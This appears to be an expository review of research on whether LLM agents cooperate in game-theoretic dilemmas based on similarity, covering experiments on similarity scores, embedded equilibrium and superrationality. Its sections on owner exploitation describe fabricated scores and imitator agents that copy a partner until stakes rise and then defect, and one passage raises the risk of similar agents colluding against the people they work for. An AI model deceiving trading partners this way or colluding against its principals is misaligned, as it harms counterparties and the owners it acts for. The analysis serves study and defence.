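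Above 1/3, mutual cooperation is thus the only similarity equilibrium. Repeated dealing, contracts and shared code all leave mutual defection as a possible equilibrium. It disappears here only because the concept assumes that an agent that starts to cooperate can expect the other to do the same. If the Lisbon agent cooperates and the Hanoi agent doesn't, the Lisbon agent still gets −1.

The concept can also fail to give any answer. In the study's version of the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller receives that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Suppose *b* is 0.45:

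- From a shared price of 2, a jump to 5 is worth 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 5 = 2.25, so the sellers want to raise their prices.
- From a shared price of 5, undercutting by 1 is worth 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 4 = 5.1, so they want to lower them.

The same temptation to undercut rules out shared prices of 3 and 4, and randomizing between prices doesn't produce an equilibrium either. Kundu and colleagues prove that this game has no similarity equilibrium when *b* is between 0.4 and 0.5. When *b* is above 2/3, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 5.

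The paper proves a more general guarantee for nearly identical agents. In any similarity equilibrium of a two-player symmetric game, a player falls short of the best payoff available to exact copies by at most (1 − *b*) times the range of its possible payoffs, where *b* is the similarity between the players. At 95% similarity, that is 5% of the range. The guarantee weakens quickly with more players, because all of them have to act alike. For eleven players who are all 95% similar to one another, the bound is about 40% of the range.

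Kundu and colleagues use the concept to describe how models decide and don't try to settle whether deciding that way is rational.

### Larger benefits, more players and different words

The researchers tested the concept's predictions on five of the models: Gemini, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemma. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 shouldn't matter, because the break-even score stays at 50%, and it made no real difference to what the models did. Making cooperation more valuable to the partner should lower the break-even score, to 20% when the researchers added 3 points for having a cooperative partner and to 10% when they added 7. With these changes, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once scores reached 10% to 30%. Claude Haiku began to cooperate at lower scores but still became less cooperative near 100%, and GPT-5.4 mini continued to defect.

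More reasoning also brought Gemini closer to the prediction. At the highest reasoning setting, it defected at similarity scores below 50% and cooperated at scores above that, whereas at a low setting it shifted gradually from defection to cooperation as the score rose.

Games with three players fit less well. In the public goods game, which CoopEval also used, a player who contributes a point loses 0.5 after getting its own share back, and gains 0.5 from each of the other two players' contributions. If each partner follows with probability *b*, the expected gain from their contributions is *b*, so contributing is worthwhile above 50%, the same threshold as in the two-player game. But only Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% upward. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, Gemma contributed only at 100%, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether.

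Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models were cautious because, at 50% similarity, the chance that both partners follow is only 25%. That may explain the caution, but it doesn't justify it in this game, since a player also benefits if just one partner follows.

Some models responded differently to the same information when it was worded differently. Describing a partner as, for example, 30% "different" or "dissimilar" instead of 70% similar had little effect on Gemini. With this wording, DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku always defected.

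In games where cooperating doesn't mean giving up a dominant action, low scores had more influence than high ones. The models also played chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. Each does best by driving on while the other swerves, but both lose 10 points if neither swerves. With no score, the models mostly swerved 90% of the time, and with a score they usually swerved even more. At 0% similarity, however, Gemma always drove straight on. The reasoning is that a player completely different from its partner can expect the partner to do the opposite. Two copies of Gemma falsely told that their similarity is 0% would therefore crash.

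### Scores from coin tosses

The earlier prompts had not explained where the similarity score came from. The researchers next told the models that both agents had taken a particular test and that the score measured how similar their answers were. They used seven published tests, including expert-level academic questions, moral dilemmas, personality questions and problems in decision theory. Another was a questionnaire on career interests, with items such as how much the respondent would like to drive a bus.

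They added three tests of their own. One put agents through the similarity experiment itself, which should be highly relevant. In the other two, an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score was how often the two random sequences matched, so it should have been irrelevant. They stated plainly in the prompt that the process did not depend on anything the agent itself produced, and they urged models to think hard about how important the test was for their decision.

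The source of the score had little effect. Models began to cooperate at slightly lower scores when the score came from decision theory, academic questions or the similarity experiment, but otherwise behaved much as they had when the score came with no explanation. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the coin and dice scores as noise, and when the random sequences matched perfectly, one of them still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to random scores much as they did to real tests, and GPT-5.4 mini defected as usual.

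People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which people were more helpful to a stranger who appeared to share their birthday.

The models also seem to have made little use of the agreement rate expected from two agents answering at random, which their prompts gave as 0% for the academic questions, 25% for the personality test and 49% for two-option moral dilemmas. An agreement rate of 60% is therefore far above chance on the academic questions but only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement on the moral dilemmas. Some of the moral questions were also easy. In one, a lifeguard can either rescue a struggling swimmer or ignore them, and two agents that both choose the rescue learn very little from this about whether they would keep a bargain.

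### Real scores and realised payoffs

After varying the score freely, the researchers tested what scores the five models would actually get. They gave each model 150 questions from each of four tests and measured similarity in two ways. The first was the rate at which two models gave the same answer. The second was each model's estimate of how similar its partner was to itself, made after reading the partner's answers and reasoning but not its own.

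All the scores fell between 62% and 99% except the agreement rate on the academic questions, which was much lower. Models that read each other's reasoning on those questions still rated themselves as highly similar, but their ratings dropped when they saw only the final answers. The ratings seem to have depended more on a familiar style of explanation than on whether the conclusions matched.

The pairs then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their real scores. The table gives the average payoff, where 1 means everyone defects and 2 means everyone cooperates.

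| Test behind the score | Agreement rate | Model's rating from answers and reasoning | Rating from answers only | Rating from reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

In this game, the average payoff minus 1 equals the share of cooperative choices. The same five models, playing the same game, therefore cooperated 73% of the time when their similarity scores came from agreement on moral dilemmas and 2% of the time when the scores came from agreement on academic questions.

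Kundu and colleagues rank the better versions of this mechanism just above mediation in CoopEval's ranking, and the best version equal to contracts. But these rankings match CoopEval's averages over four games, while the similarity payoffs come only from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition scored 0.77 and mediation 0.83. The 1.73 in the table is 0.73 on the same scale, which would put similarity below both.

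A high average payoff can also hide a poor result for one side. The best result, 1.80, is exactly what one would get if four models always cooperated and GPT-5.4 mini never did. Each time GPT-5.4 mini met a cooperator, it would get 3 and the cooperator would get 0. The two models' high similarity score would accurately reflect how they answered a personality test, but the cooperator would still have been wrong to rely on it.

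### How an owner could exploit the score

Suppose the Lisbon agent responds to scores as Gemini does, and the Hanoi furniture maker knows it. The furniture maker's simplest way to cheat is to invent a score. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could be used to manipulate deployed agents, and they advise against relying on any score that an agent can't verify.

The Hanoi furniture maker might be able to mislead the Lisbon agent without lying. It could obtain a genuine high score and then tell its agent to defect. It could also run several tests and report only the highest score. If the Lisbon agent treats coin tosses as evidence, the furniture maker could generate random sequences until two happened to match well.

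Selection would make this worse, because owners who copied the most profitable agents would spread defectors with high scores. A score that falls when an owner submits a less cooperative agent, like the neutral company's comparison described earlier, can remove the defectors' advantage.

Tewolde argues that researchers should now test such mechanisms against unusual or manipulated inputs as well as in typical conditions. For similarity scores, one useful test would add a sixth agent that copies the others' answers on every benchmark but always defects when points are at stake.

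### Same model or same reasoning

A similarity score could change a model's behaviour because the model favours its own kind, much as people favour relatives, or because it expects a similar agent to make the same choice. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) found that models changed how much they contributed to a repeated public goods game when they learned that they were playing against their own model instead of another AI agent. That result alone fits either explanation.

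*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) reports on more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The study separately varied whether the partner was the same model and whether its choices would match the model's own. Cooperation depended on the expected match. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy whose choices were correlated.

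This agrees with the reasoning Kundu and colleagues observed, in which models referred to shared conclusions and their own payoffs. It also means agents from different companies could in principle cooperate on this basis, if each had good evidence of how the other reasons.

Za and colleagues found that telling models to be rational had opposite effects in different model families. If the Lisbon and Hanoi agents ran on models from different families and both owners added that instruction, the agents could become less alike.

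Za and colleagues also developed a method for predicting a model's behaviour from its choices in 5 to 10 sample scenarios. On average, the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour in new situations. A prediction from strategic choices is a more relevant basis for trust than agreement on personality questions, but an owner could still change the agent's instructions after the samples are taken.

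### Similarity inside the models

Similar models might also do better together without knowing that they are similar. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. These form 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself.

The researchers measured similarity from the models' internal activity. They fed the same texts to both models in a pair, recorded the numbers each layer produced, and compared the patterns. In effect, they checked whether texts that produced similar activity in one model also did so in the other. Scores range from 0 to 1. Models from the same developer did not always score high, and the least similar pair was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, at 0.106.

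The pairs played four games. In one, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the secret word. In another, each model demanded a share of a dollar, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than a dollar. They also played a public goods game over five rounds and a game of predicting numbers. More similar pairs did better in all four. From the least to the most similar pair, correct guesses of the secret word rose by about 66%. In the statistical model of the public goods game, a rise in similarity from 0 to 1 was associated with 35% more money for each player.

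In the public goods and dollar games, internal similarity still predicted the results after the researchers accounted for the difference between the two models' moves, so the link wasn't simply due to similar models making similar choices. Internal similarity also remained the strongest of five predictors when the other four were whether the models were identical, came from the same family, split text into pieces the same way, or differed in size. But in that comparison, going from the lowest to the highest similarity improved results by only about 0.06 standard deviations.

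The link was strongest in the early layers, which led Potter and colleagues to suggest that similar models share a basic understanding of words and meanings. That would help models use hints and follow a partner's explanations, which they saw after each round of the repeated games. This route to cooperation differs from the one in Kundu and colleagues' experiment, where a model reasons that a similar partner will do as it does. Only the public goods game clearly rewards exploiting a cooperative partner, and over five rounds a model could also cooperate to avoid retaliation.

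Potter and colleagues calculated the internal measure from ordinary texts, separately from the games, so it would not reveal a secret instruction to defect.

Similarity also has drawbacks for teams of agents. When pairs brainstormed together and then wrote stories, short biographies and haiku, or named the best part of a vacation, more similar pairs produced fewer distinct results, with no consistent difference in quality. Kundu and colleagues raise the risk that if similar agents cooperate more easily, they may also collude more easily against the people they work for.

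### What may change with stronger models

The payoffs fix the formal thresholds, but the models' responses could change. Kundu and colleagues kept costs down by using relatively inexpensive models, mostly at low reasoning settings. Claude Haiku's collapse at scores near 100% seems especially likely to change, since it disappeared when the prompt named a test behind the score. Gemini switched more sharply at high reasoning, which suggests that stronger models may follow the expected-payoff calculation more closely.

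It is less certain that models will accept that calculation. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory. If those attitudes carry over to choices, fewer models may behave like GPT-5.4 mini, which defected even against a perfectly similar partner.

Stronger models may also be harder to deceive. DeepSeek and Gemma already discounted most coin-toss scores, and later models may also consider what a test measured and whether the owner could have changed the agent since. Future models may have encountered reports of these experiments, and Kundu and colleagues note that this could make the same tests less informative. But a model that examined its evidence carefully would also give less weight to personality tests and easy moral questions, so better judgement could reduce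 cooperation as well as deception.

The models in this study had little chance to exercise such judgement. When they chose, they saw a single similarity score and none of the answers behind it, because the researchers wanted to keep them from forming a fuller picture of their partner. An agent that saw its partner's actions in earlier games could judge the similarity for itself.

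## Agents that infer similarity from past behaviour

Two agents that deal with each other repeatedly can see how often their choices match, so nobody has to tell them how similar they are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of how an ideal agent would use this history. The agent can start to cooperate once it has enough evidence that its partner makes decisions the way it does. It may do so even if it cares only about the current round and has no reason to fear retaliation.

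### Predicting oneself and one's partner together

In the standard model, a learning agent forms beliefs about the world and then chooses an act. Its own choice gives it no information about what a partner is choosing at the same moment. Meulemans and colleagues call such an agent *decoupled*. An *embedded* agent instead forms beliefs about "universes", each of which is a hypothesis about how both the agent and everyone else will act. The agent is unsure of its own future acts, so each act it takes is evidence about which universe it is in.

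An example from the paper's appendix, adapted here to the furniture trade, shows the difference. Suppose the Lisbon agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, it and the Hanoi agent each cooperate 90% of the time, and under the second, 10% of the time. Neither agent's choice affects the other's under either hypothesis.

- **A decoupled agent** expects the Hanoi agent to cooperate with probability 0.5, whatever it does itself. The dependence gap is zero.
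- **An embedded agent** that considers cooperating treats this as evidence for the first hypothesis, which becomes 90% likely. It then expects the Hanoi agent to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it considers defecting, the figure is 0.18, so the gap is 0.64.

The embedded agent is an evidential reasoner, and a causal reasoner with the same two hypotheses would defect. Meulemans and colleagues base their theory on evidential reasoning because it opens up new ways to cooperate and because it suits current AI models, which learn correlations and can't easily work out the effects of an intervention. Neither reason shows that evidential reasoning is correct, but the second is a reason to expect it from agents built on such models.

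### How a shared history closes the distance to 1/3

In the paper's main example, two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts out assigning probability α to its partner being an exact copy of itself, and the remaining probability to its partner being an unrelated agent drawn from a pool of possible agents. The two are copies, but neither knows this.

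Because they are copies and make no random choices, they always make the same move. Let *m* be the probability that an agent drawn from the pool would have made exactly the moves seen so far. After a history of matching moves, the probability that the partner is a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α)*m*).

This is also the dependence gap, because only a copy's choice depends on the agent's own. As the history grows, *m* falls and the gap rises. With the furniture trade's payoffs, the gap exceeds 1/3 when α is greater than *m*/(2 + *m*).

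If α is 0.1, one agent in ten in the pool always defects, and the others are equally likely to cooperate or defect in each round.

| Round | Moves both have made so far | Dependence gap | Both agents now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.10 | defect |
| 2 | D | 0.17 | defect |
| 3 | D, D | 0.25 | defect |
| 4 | D, D, D | 0.34 | cooperate |
| 5 | D, D, D, C | 0.66 | cooperate |
| 6 | D, D, D, C, C | 0.80 | cooperate |

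Three rounds of mutual defection are enough for the agents to start cooperating, because their choices matched in every round. The gap then jumps, because the first cooperative move rules out the possibility that the partner always defects. With the paper's own payoffs, which require a gap of 1/2, the agents would instead defect for seven rounds and cooperate from the eighth.

The switch depends on the agents' starting beliefs. If 30% of the pool always defected, mutual defection would be weaker evidence that the other agent is a copy. The gap would never rise above 0.27, and the two copies would defect forever.

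Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large. They favour a version of Occam's razor that gives higher probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. The full theory applies this rule to every universe that a computer program could generate, which no real agent could do exactly.

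### Embedded equilibrium

A set of strategies is a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if each agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its partner's choice correlates with its own, and if nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

For a single round, let *u*(*a*, *b*) be an agent's payoff when it does *a* and its partner does *b*, and let *P*(*b* | *a*) be the probability it gives to *b* if it does *a* itself. Suppose the agent actually does *a*\* and its partner does *b*\*. The conditions, which must hold for both agents, are:

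1. *a*\* maximises the sum over *b* of *P*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*).
2. The agent is certain of what really happens: it expects itself to do *a*\*, and *P*(*b*\* | *a*\*) = 1.

The second condition places no limit on what an agent believes about acts it doesn't take. If both agents always cooperate, neither ever learns what its partner would have done had it defected. (Formally, the theory treats such beliefs as the limit of beliefs that give every act a small probability.)

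An *embedded equilibrium* removes this freedom by requiring both agents to judge untaken acts by one shared distribution *Q*, which describes how their choices are actually related. For each act *a* other than *a*\*, *P*(*b* | *a*) must equal *Q*(*b* | *a*). Biological kinship might determine *Q*, or a designer might determine it by training an agent against itself.

In the furniture trade, an agent gets 2 from mutual cooperation and expects 3*Q*(C | D) from defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium when *Q*(C | D) is at most 2/3, which means the dependence gap is at least 1/3. Mutual defection is an embedded equilibrium when *Q*(C | C) is at most 1/3. Between perfect copies, only mutual cooperation is one.

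Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in repeated games come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if they gave the true universe a nonzero probability from the start. If the agents also have the same beliefs, their behaviour approaches an embedded equilibrium.

### Cooperation among planning agents

*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that real AI agents behave in a similar way. The agents ran on foundation models (large models trained on broad data) and planned ahead instead of just producing a likely next move. In simple social dilemmas, they consistently settled into stable cooperation. The paper's explanation is that each agent infers from behaviour whether its partner is similar, and then treats its own decision to cooperate as a sign that the partner will too.

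Reciprocity can also produce stable cooperation, so the result alone does not establish this explanation. But the two explanations predict different choices after certain histories.

| Situation | Reciprocity | Similarity inference |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents have defected in every round | Keep defecting | Start cooperating after enough matching choices |
| The partner cooperated while the agent defected | Cooperate in return | Defect, because the partner seems to decide differently |
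| Both have always cooperated, and this is the last round | Defect, if only one's own payoff matters | Cooperate |

The first situation would be the most revealing, because an agent that only returns what it receives has no reason to break a run of mutual defection. The ten-round games described earlier already provide some evidence about the last situation. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the final round, which fits reciprocity. Claude Opus 4.6 often still cooperated, which fits similarity inference but also a preference for being fair.

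Fairness is a serious alternative to inferred similarity as an explanation for cooperation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had language models share network resources and compete as firms that choose how much to produce. The models tended to cooperate instead of reaching a Nash equilibrium when the prompts covered several rounds and the game allowed both sides to gain. The models' written reasoning centred on fairness.

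An agent can also study its partner closely and still cooperate out of reciprocity. The Bayesian Reciprocator, a program described in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025), interprets other players' behaviour by reasoning about their minds. It sustains cooperation in repeated games and in one-off encounters that other players can observe.

A related experiment shows how easily the cause of cooperation can be mistaken. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple strategies that reacted only to the previous round, with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. One type of network predicted its own moves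 along with everything else and planned by simulating the next 15 rounds, much like an embedded agent. These networks learned to cooperate with each other.

However, a second type of network also learned to cooperate, using a standard training method without such predictions. Both types fell back to mutual defection when the researchers identified the opponent for them or removed the simple strategies from training. If the networks had cooperated because they detected their similarity, identifying the opponent as another learner should not have stopped them.

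Weis and colleagues instead attribute the cooperation to mutual extortion. Training against varied opponents teaches a network to work out its opponent's strategy and adapt to it. An opponent can exploit this by rewarding the network just enough to keep it cooperating while taking more for itself. When two networks try this on each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. These networks were tiny compared with a language model, so this explanation may not apply to the 2026 agents. But the experiment shows that self-prediction, planning and stable cooperation can occur together without the networks inferring that they are similar.

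An agent could pass all three tests in the table without inferring that its partner is similar to it. Meulemans and colleagues construct a decoupled agent that thinks its partner may be a device that copies its current move. This agent cooperates under the same conditions as their embedded agent, but because it wrongly believes that its choice causes its partner's. To tell the two agents apart, researchers would have to examine their reasoning or internal activity as well as their moves.

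### A partner that imitates until the stakes rise

Suppose the Lisbon and Hanoi agents do trade repeatedly, and the Lisbon agent is an embedded agent with the beliefs in the first table. The Hanoi furniture maker could run a copy of it that differs only in inventing the report in any deal worth more than $50,000. The two agents would always match in smaller deals. After ten rounds of these, the Lisbon agent would be more than 99% sure it was dealing with a copy, and it would cooperate in the first large deal.

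The Hanoi side loses nothing by imitating, because it earns 2 in every round of mutual cooperation. If the large deal is *k* times the usual size, defecting in it brings an extra *k*. If the Lisbon agent then defects in the *n* remaining ordinary rounds, the Hanoi side loses 2*n*, so cheating is profitable when *k* is more than 2*n*. Lisbon could refuse any deal large enough to make cheating profitable, but it would then be relying on the threat of lost business rather than on similarity.

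A more suspicious agent would start with some probability β that its partner is an imitator. A copy and an imitator behave identically in small deals, so no number of small deals changes their relative probabilities. After a long history, the dependence gap in the large deal is close to α/(α + β), which exceeds 1/3 only if β is less than twice α. The agent's decision in the large deal therefore depends on its starting probabilities.

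Occam's razor is a poor safeguard against imitators. An imitator is a copy plus a short rule, so its description is only slightly longer than a copy's. Under Occam's razor, each extra bit halves the probability, so a rule that takes ten bits to describe would make imitators about a thousand times less likely than copies. But the actual number of imitators depends on how profitable imitation is, and owners can easily add a ten-bit rule.

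The theory limits how often an agent can be badly surprised. If an agent gave the true universe a starting probability of 1/1,000, its expected total prediction error over all rounds is at most about 10 bits. But that limit does not account for the money at stake in each error, and an error on one large deal may ruin an owner.

A partner can also exploit an agent that adapts without imitating that agent. Weis and colleagues froze a network that had learned to adapt to its opponents and trained a new network only against it. The new network learned to draw the frozen one into unequal cooperation. In one version, the new network earned about 1.25 points per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

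### Histories that reveal too little

Honest partners may instead have a history too short or too ordinary to show that they are alike. With α at 0.1, the gap passes 1/3 once *m* falls below 0.22. That takes three matching choices if an unrelated agent would have made the same choice half the time, and 30 if it would have done so 95% of the time. Matching on easy decisions is therefore weak evidence of similarity, as is matching on the easy moral questions in the tests behind some similarity scores. The payment data described earlier suggest that many agents will not have 30 dealings to learn from.

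Real copies may also fail to recognise each other. The copies in the theory's example never choose at random, so a single mismatch would prove the partner wasn't a copy. Two runs of the same language model often differ by chance, so an agent would have to treat each match and mismatch as weaker evidence. The agent would also need to see what its partner did, which is hard in the furniture trade.

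Language models may instead infer similarity too readily. Kundu and colleagues found that the models they tested did this after reading each other's reasoning. An agent might therefore pass as similar to a model just by imitating its style of explanation.

### Whether this replaces Nash equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues propose replacing Nash equilibrium with embedded equilibrium to describe how modern AI agents behave. Yet eight of the nine models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected in the plain one-shot game, as Nash equilibrium predicts.

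The theory is consistent with one-shot defection, because an embedded agent without a shared history has only its starting belief in similarity, and it defects if that belief is too weak. The 2026 result also concerns agents that plan, whereas the nine models only answered a prompt. But the defection fits poorly with the argument that Occam's razor favours a strong starting belief. Most of the models cooperated once the prompt described their partner as fully similar, so they were willing to act on similarity but did not assume it. GPT-5.4 mini defected even then, so embedded equilibrium does not describe its behaviour.

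Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for agents whose choices are unrelated. Embedded equilibrium therefore includes Nash equilibrium and adds further outcomes, so "replacement" is also a misleading word for it. The outcome it predicts depends on *Q*, and nobody yet knows what *Q* is for two agents from different companies.

The subjective version rules out even fewer outcomes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents must also learn what their actions will earn them, any combination of non-random strategies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would bring disaster, so it would never try one and never discover its mistake. Subjective Nash equilibrium has the same weakness. To predict whether two particular agents will cooperate, a researcher would first have to measure how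 each believes its partner would respond if it acted differently.

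## Cooperation between agents that never interact

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can watch what the other does. Suppose instead that the Lisbon and Hanoi agents can't exchange messages, have no shared history, and will never find out what the other did. Each knows only that the other makes decisions in much the same way as it does. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that this similarity is enough to make cooperation rational, even between civilisations too far apart to meet.

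### The twin dilemma and Newcomb's problem

The debate began with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle Nozick published in 1969. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take box B alone or take both boxes. A predictor that is almost always right has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever box B holds, but nearly everyone who takes both leaves with only $1,000.

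"Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem", a 1979 paper by the philosopher David Lewis, argues that the two problems are the same. In the twin dilemma described earlier, the twin takes the place of the predictor. The twin's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to the player, like a full box B, and defecting adds $1,000, like box A. No prediction is needed, because the argument requires only a good chance that the two choices match. If that chance is the same whichever act the player chooses, an evidential reasoner cooperates when the chance exceeds 50.05%.

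Lewis himself favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and therefore defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Comparing the two problems doesn't settle whether he was right, but someone who takes one box will find it hard to justify defecting against a close enough twin.

### Superrationality

The argument for cooperating is best known as *superrationality*, the name Douglas Hofstadter gave it in 1983. Oesterheld (2017) restates it with a game in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't talk to each other. Each can answer C, which gives every other player $2, or D, which gives the sender $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and $5 if everyone answers D. A lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing, so whatever the others answer, a player gets $5 more by answering D.

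Hofstadter assumes that all the players are rational, have the same information and know this about each other. If the problem has one rational answer, they will all find it and make the same choice. Each player will then get either $38 or $5, and C leads to the $38. Hofstadter compares this to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it.

In practice, clever people don't all reach the same answer. When Hofstadter put a similar game to 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similar decision-making instead of shared rationality. Nineteen exact copies of a player, reasoning deterministically in identical circumstances, must give the same answer as the original. Small differences, such as a lost childhood memory or a letter printed in another font, barely weaken the link between their answers if they don't affect the reasoning.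 For an evidential reasoner, cooperating is better when the other players are, on average, more than 5/38 (about 13 percentage points) more likely to cooperate if the reasoner cooperates than if it defects.

Evidential and functional reasoners reach this conclusion in different ways. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) write in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that, for evidential reasoners, the right act is the one with the best distribution of outcomes. To evaluate cooperating, an agent considers only the possible worlds in which it cooperates, and in most of those its twin cooperates too.

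A functional reasoner treats both agents as running the same procedure. If it compared cooperation and defection while holding the Hanoi agent's choice fixed, it would be considering a world in which one calculation has two different answers.

### The causal reply

As Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, causal reasoners also want the best distribution of outcomes, but they treat whatever they can't control as fixed. The correlation gives the Lisbon agent no control over the Hanoi agent's choice, so cooperating costs it $1,000 and gains it nothing.

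Defenders of cooperating and one-boxing usually reply that people who do so end up richer. The blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* responds with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A player who can see the money is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Almost everyone who takes only one still leaves with a million, because the predictor rewards people disposed to do so, while most of those who take both get $1,000. On this view, one-boxers end up richer because the predictor rewards irrational people, so their wealth does not show that their choice is rational.

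Philosophers have leaned towards the causal side. Oesterheld, who favours the other side, cites a survey published in 2014 in which about 30% chose both boxes and 20% chose one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to choose both.

A causal reasoner can still have a reason to cooperate if it commits to cooperating before it is copied. Suppose it learns today that someone will copy it tonight, and that it and its copies will play the 20-player game tomorrow for a thousand times the money. By committing now, it causes all 20 players to cooperate and gets $38,000 instead of $5,000. A developer whose model will act for both sides of a trade is in a similar position before releasing it.

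But this reasoning applies only to copies made after the commitment. If the Lisbon and Hanoi agents are already running, neither can cause the other to have made the same commitment.

### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed an equilibrium concept for choices that may be correlated. A Nash equilibrium treats the players' choices as independent. A *dependency equilibrium* instead starts from one joint probability distribution *P* over the players' acts. It requires every act *a* that a player takes with positive probability to maximise the conditional expected payoff

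Σ *P*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*),

where the sum runs over the other player's acts *b*. If an act has probability zero, *P*(*b* | *a*) is undefined, so Spohn treats *P* as the limit of distributions that give every act a small probability.

Suppose that in the furniture trade either both agents cooperate, with probability 1 − ε, or both defect, with probability ε. An agent's payoff is then 2 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, however small ε is. As ε shrinks to zero, the distribution approaches mutual cooperation, which is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

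Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If each agent independently cooperates with probability ε, defecting yields 3ε and cooperating yields 3ε − 1. In one mixed equilibrium, both agents cooperate a third of the time, both defect a third of the time, and each of the two mismatches occurs a sixth of the time. The dependence gap is then 1/3, and either act yields 1 on average.

Like the embedded equilibrium described earlier, the concept specifies the correlations under which cooperation is stable, but two agents can't use it to find out which correlation they have.

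### Adding up small gaps

Oesterheld applies superrationality to agents in distant parts of the universe, or in other universes if they exist. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many beings who think about cooperation the way we do. We can't interact with them, but if we choose to help them, our choice is evidence that similar beings elsewhere are choosing to help us.

Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. This person can do 1 more unit of good by their own standards, or 100 units by the standards of people who value art, science and happy lives. Far away, someone who cares about art has almost run out of ways to add to it, but could easily relieve a lot of suffering. If each helps the other's cause, both gain far more than they give up. With a single counterpart, an evidential reasoner expects to gain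 by helping if the probability that the counterpart helps is more than 1/100 higher given that the reasoner helps than given that they don't.

Having many counterparts can lower the threshold much further. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by *c*, and each of *N* other agents would add *b* to it by cooperating. If *g* is the average gap, the expected number of other cooperators is *Ng* higher if the agent cooperates, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *Ngb* > *c*. Oesterheld gives the example of a billion agents who are each 1% more likely to cooperate if we do, which would make our cooperation evidence of ten million more cooperators.

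However, *N* lowers the threshold only if each agent's cooperation benefits all the others. In another of Oesterheld's calculations, *n* perfectly correlated agents each help *k* randomly chosen members of the group. Each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of being helped by any given member, and there are *n* members, so each agent receives *kb* on average. With an average gap of *g*, cooperating is worthwhile when *gkb* > *c*, whatever the size of the group.

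The table applies these formulas to the furniture trade's payoffs, where cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives 3 to each agent it benefits.

| Who benefits when one agent cooperates | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| One near-copy | 1/3 |
| Each of 1,000 others | 1/3,000 |
| Each of 1,000,000 others | 1/3,000,000 |
| One agent chosen at random from 1,000,000 | 1/3 |

Large numbers help when one act can serve a value that many agents share. If a million agents want there to be more happy people anywhere in the universe, creating one happy society gives each of them what it wants. Large numbers don't help furniture makers who trade in pairs, even if there are a million of them, because an honest report benefits only the side that receives it.

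Oesterheld argues that it doesn't matter if 99.99% of agents are free riders, whose choices have no correlation with ours. This is true if free riders can benefit without reducing what others receive. But if each act helps only a limited number of randomly chosen agents, free riders receive most of the help. If the gap is 1% for the remaining one agent in 10,000, the average gap across all agents is one in a million, and each act would have to benefit more than 333,000 agents.

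Nobody could measure a gap of 1 in 3,000,000, because detecting it statistically would require trillions of observed pairs of choices. The argument therefore depends on a prior judgement that the average gap is positive.

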